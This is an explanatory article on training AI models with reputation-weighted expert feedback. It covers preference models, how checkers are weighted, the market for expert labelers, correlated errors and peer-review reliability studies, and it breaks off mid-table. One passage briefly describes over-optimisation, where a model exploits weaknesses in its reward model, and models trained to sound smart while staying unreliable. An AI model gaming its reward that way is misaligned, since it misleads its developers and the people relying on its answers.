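# Reputation-weighted expert feedback as a training signal for capable AI models

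## How expert judgements become a training signal

Reputation-weighted expert feedback is a way of training AI models on the judgements of qualified people. A developer asks experts, such as doctors, lawyers or mathematicians, to assess what a model has written. Their feedback can be grades, comparisons, corrections or written criteria. The developer then combines this feedback, giving more weight to the people it trusts more, and turns the result into a reward, which is a number the model is trained to increase.

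Training needs a numerical score, and most professional work does not come with one. A computer can count the tests that a piece of code passes, and a mechanical checker can verify a proof in a formal language. A diagnosis, a legal memo or a proof in ordinary mathematical prose has no such test. The patient's outcome may take months to appear, the legal question may never reach a court, and a specialist may need weeks to read the proof. Developers therefore ask people to judge the work, but fewer people can do this as models improve. Palazzolo describes this problem in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, at a time when both OpenAI and Anthropic were relying more on expert teachers. The method's future with capable models depends on whether many experts, suitably weighted, can together judge work that none of them could fully check alone.

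### From one judgement to an updated model

Suppose a model reads the notes of a patient with chest pain and writes two answers. The diagnosis in answer A is a clot in the lung, and in answer B it is inflammation around the heart. Three cardiologists read both answers as checkers, people who judge a model's output whether or not they could have produced it (the technical literature mostly uses "annotator"). The developer can ask each checker to grade each answer out of ten or to make a preference comparison, a judgement that one of two outputs is better. Comparisons became the standard choice partly because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method.

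Two of the cardiologists prefer A and one prefers B. If all three judgements count equally, A wins. But suppose the developer finds that the dissenter has a much better record than the other two, and gives that judgement a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1 each. A weight is the factor by which one checker's judgement counts in the combined judgement. B now wins by 3 to 2, so although the three opinions haven't changed, the model will learn to prefer B instead of A.

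*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the standard process into four steps: people rank outputs, the developer aggregates the rankings, a reward model learns from the aggregate, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward outputs that score well. The reward model is trained to predict checkers' judgements. Developers often build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the last layer with a part that outputs a single number. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The cardiologists never see most of these answers, so the training relies on their few thousand verdicts to judge a far larger number of cases, and any mistake in weighting those verdicts affects the new scores too.

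The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a hidden reward r and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the gap between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If the two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a checker prefers answer A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to make the checkers' recorded preferences as probable as possible, then trains the language model to write answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and applies the same formula to the language model's own probabilities for the two answers, relative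 to those of a reference copy.

In RLHF the training objective also contains a penalty. The developer maximises the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and not get any better, a failure known as over-optimisation.

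The formula depends only on differences between rewards, which matters particularly for expert feedback. Adding 5 to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can teach a reward model that answer A is better than answer B, but not that A is good. If the patient actually has a torn aorta, both answers are dangerously wrong, but the cardiologists' careful preference is still recorded as a win for one answer.

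The other concerns the weights. In the standard fit that Liu and colleagues set out, every comparison counts equally, so a checker who completes 500 comparisons has ten times the influence of one who completes 50, even though nobody chose those weights. A developer who wants different weights must apply them either by combining the votes on each item before the fit, as in the example above, or by multiplying each comparison's term in the fit by its checker's weight.

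### Credential, reputation score, measured accuracy

Credentials are the easiest grounds on which the dissenting cardiologist might be given a weight of 3. Degrees, licences and posts are formal signs of expertise that exist before the person has judged anything, and a recruiter can verify them in minutes. In practice, credentials mostly determine who is admitted, which amounts to a weight of one for those people and zero for everyone else. They do little to distinguish among the people admitted, and a licence in cardiology covers the whole field, including parts its holder has not thought about since the examination.

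A reputation score is a number that a platform or community gives a person based on their past contributions and other people's votes. It changes with the person's conduct, so it can distinguish between two people with the same degree. It also depends on what voters like. A checker who writes quick, clear and agreeable answers can earn a high score in a community where few voters could catch an error.

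Measured accuracy comes closest to what a developer wants to know. The organiser mixes in seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the expert does not, and counts how often the expert gets them right. Because somebody must already know the answers, seed questions tend to come from settled parts of a field, while the developer needs help with the unsettled parts. The weight is meaningful only if good performance on settled questions carries over to unsettled ones. Also, if the developer's staff wrote the answer key, a high score shows agreement with the staff, which is the same as accuracy only where the staff are right.

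These grounds can conflict for the same person. A professor may have the best credential in the group, no reputation score, and a middling record on seed questions. Adding the three into one number hides the conflict. Which ground to use depends on what the checkers are meant to do.

### Evidence about facts, authority over values

Coyne, a philosopher writing about annotation in general, distinguishes three roles for checkers. In the extension model, they stand in for the developer's staff and try to judge as the staff would, so the developer is free to overrule them. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project largely worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cutoff when choosing labelers. In the evidence model, a checker's judgement gives the developer a reason to believe something, and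 a developer who simply ignored it would be acting irrationally. In the authority model, checkers settle a question because of their standing, as a legislature does, and the developer has a reason to comply even while thinking they are mistaken.

Experts' judgements are evidence when there is a fact for them to get right, such as whether a cited case supports a memo's claim or whether the third step of a proof follows from the second. For these questions, Coyne thinks the developer should choose checkers by their knowledge and, if necessary, exclude people without it. Agreement among the checkers then suggests that they have found the right answer, so it is defensible to take the majority's verdict.

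Some questions depend on values, such as how bluntly a model should tell a patient about a poor prognosis or how much legal risk it should encourage a small business to run. Coyne argues that checkers can have authority over such questions only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, and probably only if the developer has consented to be bound by them. A panel of oncologists represents only oncologists. When two experts disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but disagreement among the public about values may be exactly what the developer should record. A weight that suppresses the minority discards that information.

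Weights based on credential, reputation or accuracy therefore belong to the evidence model. They give a profession extra votes when applied to questions of value, where its members have no better standing than their patients or clients. Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and designing the process for each. For the legal memo, that would mean asking lawyers whether the memo states the law correctly and asking a representative group how cautious the advice should be. Professional judgement cannot always be split this way. What counts as acceptable medical care depends partly on what competent doctors accept, so their opinions on that question are evidence of the standard and also help to set it.

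Coyne also describes a danger in mixing the roles. A developer can advertise that it defers to independent experts while choosing experts who agree with its staff and overriding them when they disagree. The experts then appear responsible for a harmful answer, though the developer kept most of the control.

### The market for expert judgement

A handful of intermediaries recruit most of the experts and sell their work to AI developers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), Mercor supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with tens of thousands of professionals on part-time contracts. The company was founded in 2023 and reached a valuation of $10 billion within three years. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and now has annualised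 revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training, as Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

Advertised pay follows credentials closely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives hourly rates of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. A few people earn $1,000 an hour, according to the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Typical earnings appear lower. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article carried in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day in total. That averages roughly $130 each per day, so most of them must work short days or earn much less per hour than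 the attorneys.

Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 of these workers, traces a change in their work to a worry that models were reaching a plateau. Models trained on people's grades of their answers had become very good at sounding smart but remained too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer could check whether the code ran. AI companies responded by paying professionals to write detailed lists of criteria for good work, which the industry calls rubrics, in fields that have no automatic test.

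A rubric for the legal memo might award five points for naming the controlling statute and three for applying the right time limit, and deduct four for relying on an overruled case. Unlike a preference comparison, a rubric can give two bad answers low scores. Dzieza found the work divided among people who write rubrics, people who grade the rubrics, people who grade chatbot answers against them, and people who write the ideal answer that a rubric implies. Developers often want rubrics only for tasks at which their model still fails, so the expert must first find such a task.

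When one lawyer writes the rubric and ten apply it, an omission in the rubric can affect all ten grades. If the author forgot the time limit, for example, all ten graders will pass a memo that ignores it. The rubric's author therefore has more influence than any weight on the graders would suggest.

Working conditions also affect the training signal. Contractors told Dzieza that new tasks appeared at short notice and that colleagues rushed to claim them before they ran out. One retail expert saw the target time per task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and some contractors secretly use chatbots to keep up. If every completed task counts equally in training, a system like this gives the most influence to the fastest and most available workers, who are unlikely to be senior specialists with full-time practices.

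### When a crowd beats its members, and when it does not

The usual argument for asking several experts comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, who showed that a majority vote can be more accurate than a single voter. Suppose 11 voters answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least six of them are. The chance that exactly k voters are right is C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 11. For k from 6 to 11, this comes to 22.1%, 23.6%, 17.7%, 8.9%, 2.7% and 0.4%, which add up to about 75%. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

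By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 voters is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%. Experts can do worse than a coin flip on a question with two answers if the wrong answer is more convincing than the right one, and the older method of training produced models that were good at sounding right.

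Accuracy also varies from question to question, so a majority vote can improve accuracy much less than the theorem suggests. Suppose experts are right 80% of the time on easy items and 40% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Each expert's average accuracy is 60%, as before. A majority of 11 gets about 99% of the easy items right but only 25% of the hard ones, for an average of 62%. The developer has paid eleven people to gain two percentage points, and a single expert would have been more accurate on the hard items, where the developer needed help.

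What has failed in this example is independence. Hard items mislead everybody at once, and a mistake that many checkers make together is a shared error, which adding checkers does not remove. For grades on a numerical scale the effect has an exact form. Let each expert's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. One can then think of each error as the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ², identical for everyone, and a personal part with variance (1−ρ)σ², independent across people. Averaging n grades divides the variance of the personal part by n and leaves the shared part as it was:

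variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

A group of n fully independent experts would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal shows that a correlated group of n experts is equivalent to n / [1 + (n−1)ρ] independent experts. This number stays below 1/ρ however large the group is.

| Correlation between experts' errors (ρ) | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | Upper limit |
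|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ρ = 0.3, a group of any size is worth at most about 3.3 independent judges. At the $400 an hour that recruiters advertise for civil rights attorneys, going from 10 attorneys to 100 on a one-hour task costs another $36,000 and adds the equivalent of a little over half an independent judge. Lowering the correlation among the original ten from 0.3 to 0.1 helps far more, nearly doubling their worth. A developer might try to do that by recruiting people who trained in different places, keeping the checkers from seeing one another's grades, or having several experts write rubrics separately.

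Weighting the experts' judgements does not remove the limit. If the weights add up to one and S is the sum of their squares, the variance of the weighted average is σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)S]. S is smallest, at 1/n, when all the weights are equal, so among equally accurate experts any other weighting makes the result noisier. With the cardiologists' weights of 1, 1 and 3, S is 0.44, and even if their errors were independent, the result would be only as precise as an equally weighted average of 2.3 such judges. Unequal weights help when the experts differ enough in accuracy to outweigh this added noise. They reduce the shared part of the error only if they favour people who are less subject to it, and weights based on credentials may do the reverse by favouring people who learned the same things from the same teachers.

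Collecting more cases doesn't remove the errors that experts share. A reward model fitted to thousands of cases smooths out much of the personal error, because one cardiologist's slip on one patient has no pattern to learn. But if most cardiologists make the same mistake about a certain kind of patient, the reward model will learn that mistake as part of what a good answer looks like.

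## How far expert reviewers agree about the same paper

Peer review is the longest-studied case of credentialed experts grading difficult work. A journal, conference or funder sends a paper or proposal to a few specialists, who score it and write comments, and an editor or committee then decides whether to accept or fund it. Reviewers mostly work unpaid and have weeks to finish, while the contractors who grade AI output are paid by the hour and often race to claim tasks. In both cases, the organiser needs to know whether different experts would have reached a different judgement.

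### One paper, two committees

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice directly tested how far reviewers agree about the same paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about 10% of the submissions at random, divided the reviewers into two groups and had each group judge the chosen papers independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both groups accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

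The committees therefore agreed on 74% of the papers, but most of that agreement would have happened by chance. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44. If each had drawn its papers from a hat, they would have agreed on about 61%, mainly because both rejected most of what they saw. Cohen's kappa is a measure of how far judges get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

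A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges did no better than the hat.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version of the experiment from 2021, when NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions. They compared decisions on 882 papers, and this time the committees did not know that any paper had a duplicate. If two committees each accept papers at random at a rate *a*, they should disagree on a fraction 2*a*(1−*a*) of them. At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, random decisions would therefore produce disagreement on 35.1% of papers.

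| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Splits expected if acceptance were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Papers rejected by one committee that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, the committees disagreed only about a third less than they would have by chance, and repeating the review process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it depends on fewer than 50 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 62% of the accepted papers would be accepted again. The 2021 result makes a value near the middle of that range much more likely.

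Some of the disagreements involved borderline decisions. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, could mark a recommendation as borderline. Disagreement fell to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting it as a conflict if one committee rejected a paper and the other marked it a borderline acceptance, or if one accepted it and the other marked it a borderline rejection. They also showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the disagreement. In 48% of the answers the chair called the paper a toss-up, in 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right.

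The committees also split on papers that were not borderline, sometimes because one found an incorrect proof or a close earlier result that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. A developer who treats three or four matching grades as proof that an answer is good should expect some cases like these.

### Why greater selectivity makes decisions more arbitrary

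The two committees' average scores in 2021 had a correlation of 0.586, so a paper that got an exceptional score from one committee usually got a score closer to the mean from the other. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the first committee places a paper two standard deviations above the mean. The second committee will place it, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations above. That is within the top quarter of papers, which starts at 0.67 standard deviations, but well below the top 3%, which starts at 1.88.

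Under these assumptions, a paper in one committee's top quarter has a 53% chance of being in the other's top quarter. For the top 3%, the chance is about 25%. The chance is lower even though the reviewers are equally good in both cases, because the stricter cutoff selects more heavily for papers that were lucky in their reviewers.

The real committees agreed even less about which papers deserved the conference's prestigious talks and spotlights. One recommended 29 of the duplicated papers and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists, 8% better than chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that chairs also consider how widely a paper will interest the audience, so differences in taste may explain part of the disagreement. A developer who trains only on a model's top-rated answers also depends on ratings at the top of the scale, where they are unreliable.

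### From verdicts to scores

Kappa suits yes-or-no verdicts. The usual measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers. It is 1 when reviewers agree on each paper's score and the scores differ between papers, and 0 when a score depends only on who gave it.

Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from 2014 and divided the variance into three parts. Differences between papers contributed 1.28, differences in reviewers' general generosity contributed 0.24, and reviewers' individual opinions of particular papers contributed 1.27. The intraclass correlation is therefore 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27), or 0.46. It rises to 0.50 if the organisers first correct for generosity, for example by raising a harsh reviewer's scores, and individual opinions then account for the other half of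 the variance.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses a similar division to estimate, without convening both committees, how their decisions would differ. It covers 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Huang first estimates, for each year, how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the papers. A second model, fitted to past decisions, converts a set of scores into an acceptance or a rejection. Huang then simulates two new sets of reviewers for each paper and records whether the decisions match.

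Differences between papers accounted for 38–58% of the variation. With the three or four reviewers per paper that ICLR normally used, the simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers. Adding reviewers reduced disagreement a little. In 2025, for example, it was 30.3% with two reviewers and 24.2% with four.

These estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, excluding withdrawn papers. The real committees split on 26.6% of the remaining papers, but simulated committees of four split on only 21.9%. Part of the reason may be that ICLR's public scores date from after the reviewers' discussion, so the model counts agreement reached through discussion as agreement about quality. The simulation also leaves out the chairs' unpredictability. Adding it raises the figure to 25.7%, but Huang does not claim to know the total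 error. The check is lenient, since a simulation with much noisier reviewers also passed it.

Huang found no robust sign that decisions became less stable as ICLR's submissions grew about 24-fold. However, offering reviewers fewer scores can increase apparent agreement without improving their judgement. In 2020, when ICLR offered only four scores, all reviewers gave the same score for 23.7% of papers, compared with between 4.7% and 13.1% in other years.

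### Journals and grant panels

Reviewers in older fields agree no more than those in machine learning. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of inter-rater reliability, which is how far independent reviewers of the same manuscript agree beyond chance. The studies covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17. Neither the discipline nor hiding the authors' names made a detectable difference.

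Even the estimate of 0.34 may be too high. Larger studies tended to find lower reliability, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies are published mainly when they find high reliability. When the analysis gives large studies more weight, the estimate is 0.23.

Some journal editors and researchers object that kappa exaggerates disagreement. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95 of 100 manuscripts, agree on 91 approvals and one rejection, and split on the other eight. They agree 92% of the time, but they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, an analysis of the German journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt International, uses an alternative kappa and finds substantial agreement about acceptance, though not about rejection. The objection is fair if the organiser wants to know how often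 reviewers will disagree, but it matters less for telling good work from bad, because reviewers who approve nearly everything provide little information about which work is good.

Grant reviewers can also give similar scores even when the reliability of a single review is low. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?* The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funder with the lowest reliability, the Foundation Dam, also had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores. Its applications received similar scores, so even small differences of opinion were large compared with the differences between applications. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement about European Union research fellowships and other grants, and suggests that the high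 quality of the proposals may partly explain it. As models improve and their answers become more alike in quality, a developer could see the same combination of high agreement and low reliability.

Reliability was lower still in a simulation of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) gave 25 real applications to 43 reviewers and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Each reviewer scored consistently, but *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

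Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together, but different panels still disagreed. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of reviewers and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. A developer who lets checkers confer before grading therefore cannot use their agreement as evidence that another group would agree.

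### How much depends on the judge

Some differences between judges, such as a habit of scoring low, are easy to correct, while others depend on what each judge values. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) separate these two kinds of difference in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, using 239,521 ratings by 12,649 specialists on H1 Connect, a platform where invited experts recommend published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional.

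In the simplest model in a study published in July 2026, differences in the judges' severity explained 26% of the variation in ratings, and differences between papers explained 18%. The researchers then used the tags that judges attach to papers, such as "New Finding" or "Technical Advance", to let each judge value such qualities differently. In this model the judges explained 61% of the variation, including 49% from their individual priorities, and the papers and the journals that published them explained 7%. The 49% fell to 0.6% when the researchers shuffled the tags at random, so it is unlikely to come merely from the model's greater flexibility. The gender and location of authors and judges explained less than 1% of the variation.

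The ratio of 61 to 7 probably overstates what a developer would see on an ordinary panel. Papers averaged only about 1.2 ratings each, so most allow no direct comparison between judges. The main result did hold when the researchers kept only papers and judges with at least two ratings. The judges also chose which papers to recommend, which removed most weak work before anyone rated it. Because the judge who rates a paper also tags it, a tag may reflect the judge's opinion as much as the paper's content.

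Correcting for severity would probably achieve little in the Norwegian reviews. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing every reviewer's tendency to score high or low would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. This also limits what weights can do, because a reviewer's weight applies to everything they judge. Unless the organiser estimates separate weights for different kinds of work, weighting cannot account for someone who judges one application well and the next poorly.

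### How many reviewers a reliable score needs

If reviewers' opinions differ independently, averaging them helps at a predictable rate. Let T be the variance that comes from real differences between papers and E the variance that comes from one reviewer's opinion. The reliability of one review is r = T / (T + E). Averaging k reviews leaves T unchanged and divides E by k, so the reliability of the average is

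R = T / (T + E/k)

Dividing the top and bottom by T + E replaces T with r and E with 1 − r. Multiplying both by k then gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Solving it for k gives the number of reviewers needed for a target reliability:

k = R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)]

If one review has a reliability of 0.34, the figure from Bornmann and colleagues, three reviewers together reach a reliability of about 0.61 (1.02 / 1.68). Reaching 0.9 would take 18 reviewers (0.594 / 0.034, or about 17.5, rounded up).

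| Source of the single-review reliability | One review | Average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.75 | Reviewers needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Dam grants | 0.18 | 0.40 | 14 | 41 |
| Research Council of Norway grants | 0.23 | 0.47 | 11 | 31 |
| Journal manuscripts, pooled | 0.34 | 0.61 | 6 | 18 |
| NeurIPS 2014, corrected for generosity | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 | 9 |

Researchers commonly treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. Few organisers have enough reviewers to go much above that. If NeurIPS had wanted 18 reviews for each of its 9,122 submissions in 2021, its roughly 8,000 reviewers would have had to read about 20 papers each.

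The last row of the table is probably too optimistic. The committees' average scores in 2014 correlated at 0.55. If each average came from three reviewers, the formula gives a reliability of only 0.29 for one review. Huang makes the same calculation for 2021 and gets 0.32 with three reviewers or 0.26 with four. These values are close to those for journals and grants. The higher estimate of 0.50 comes from comparing reviewers within the same process, where they can read one another's comments and adjust their scores, as the NIH panels did.

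A more serious limit for judging correctness is that the formula counts reviewers' shared errors as reliability, because T contains everything they see in the same way. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that both accept papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly.

### Errors that reviewers miss

To measure accuracy rather than agreement, researchers plant errors in a paper and count how many each reviewer finds. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the British Medical Journal. On average, the reviewers commented on two. Hiding the authors' identities or asking reviewers to sign their reports did not help them find more.

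Schroter, Black and colleagues tested reviewer training at the same journal in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training, and sent them three papers with nine major errors in each. On average, reviewers found no more than about three of the nine errors in a paper, and training made only a slight difference.

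Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a similar experiment at a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024, with the organisers' help. Shah described it at the NeurIPS session *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). The researchers made three versions of a paper, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. They put the errors in the main text, so that reviewers could not blame a missed error on skipping an appendix, and collected 79 reviews.

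The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025) reports that 54 reviewers made no comment on the faulty part, 19 thought it was sound and one wrote that it looked "really fishy". The newspaper gives these numbers for the version with the most blatant error, but they add up to 74, nearly all the reviews of the three versions combined, so they may describe the whole experiment. Either way, far more reviewers endorsed the error than questioned it, so a majority vote of those who commented would have passed it.

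Shah warns against generalising from this one experiment. Conference reviewers also have to judge novelty and importance, and some of the 54 may never have checked the faulty step. A developer could reasonably expect better results from an expert whose only task is to check that step. But an overall grade may come from an expert who never checked a crucial step.

Greater expertise does not reliably produce more agreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, a study of research funding applications, finds that pairs of more expert reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding about as often as pairs of less expert ones. In Norway, Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists in an application's subject to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. The specialists may have noticed real problems on which informed people differ,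 or they may have received harder applications. Reviewers responsible for a more thorough review disagreed about 6% less. The proportion of young reviewers made no clear difference, though age is a poor proxy for experience. None of these comparisons shows who was right, so they neither support nor rule out giving senior reviewers more weight.

The wider evidence on training reviewers is also discouraging. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent Cochrane systematic review that found only ten controlled trials of such training and no clear evidence that any method works. Organisers also have trouble telling which reviewers are good. In a randomised trial that Shah described, researchers lengthened reviews without adding useful information. When people rated the reviews, the padded ones averaged 4.29 for quality on a seven-point scale, and the originals 3.73. Weighting reviewers by such ratings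 would give more influence to those who pad their reviews.

*Publishing Without Journals* (Lorig, 2026) describes a study published in 1982 by the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci. They resubmitted 12 articles to the journals that had already printed them, replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with obscure ones. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in method. Either the first reviewers had missed those flaws or the second group had been harsher on unknown institutions. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but both suggest that a reviewer's verdict depends on more than the article itself.

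### Weak work, strong work and different standards

Defenders of peer review often argue that it filters out weak work even if it ranks strong work badly, and the expertise study appears to support this. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Similarly, in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the second committee overturned 14.9% of rejections but 50.6% of acceptances.

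Much of this contrast arises because few papers are accepted, so a second committee will confirm most rejections whatever its members know. Committees that accepted papers at random in 2021 would have overturned 22.7% of each other's rejections and 77.3% of each other's acceptances. Both figures were about 35% lower for the real committees. Reviewers can also agree on a rejection while giving different scores. In the expertise study, reviewers' scores differed more for the poorer applications, but both scores were usually below the funding threshold.

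Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 with the papers' citations seven years later. The correlation was close to zero (0.05) for the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers had been better at identifying poor papers than good ones.

The comparison is not quite equal, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations also measure attention more than correctness. Reviewers rejected some influential papers, the most cited of which had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. The evidence supports using reviewers to remove clearly poor work more than using them to pick the best, but it does not show that they remove poor work accurately.

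The best predictor of citations among accepted papers was the confidence that reviewers reported, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that this is because reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which also attract more citations. Consistent with this, the two committees' confidence in the same paper had a correlation of 0.39, although the committees had different members. A developer who weights grades by stated confidence could therefore give the most weight to grades of the model's clearest answers, regardless of who gave those grades.

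Another reply to the figures is that some disagreement is useful. Bornmann and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar, who thought that too much agreement was a sign that the reviewers were not diverse enough. A theorist may object to a proof and an experimentalist to a missing comparison. Both can be right even if their scores differ, and an organiser who replaced the experimentalist with a second theorist might increase agreement but miss more errors. The 2021 survey of NeurIPS authors also suggests that there is no single right answer about overall merit, since co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

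This reply works for questions of importance or taste, but not for whether a proof is correct. A single overall score mixes these questions and leaves each reviewer to decide how to weigh them. Cortes and Lawrence recommend asking for separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, and having the committee agree on how to combine them. That resembles Coyne's advice to split the annotation of AI output into dimensions. Splitting up the review would also help when only one reviewer finds an error. If one reviewer in four discovers that a proof fails, averaging the four scores only lowers the grade slightly, whereas a separate report of the error gives the other three something they can check.

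## How reliably experts judge the output of AI models

Two studies from 2026 measured how much experts agree when they judge AI output. In one, three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers about mental health agreed about as little as grant reviewers do. In the other, thirty mathematicians who refereed AI-written proofs usually reached the same verdict. Both groups were well qualified, so credentials do not explain the difference.

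### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. They varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four models, the newest being GPT-5 from August 2025, each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists then rated all 360 answers on eight factors without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated each factor from 1 to 5, with 5 the best and a written description of each level. Before rating the answers, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and comparing practice ratings.

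The table gives the intraclass correlation for one psychiatrist's ratings and for the average of all three. The fourth column shows the result of applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the single-psychiatrist correlation, and the last column compares the psychiatrists' average ratings.

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 | Gap between highest and lowest average |
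|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 | 1.69 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 | 0.82 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 | 1.24 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 9 | 0.73 |
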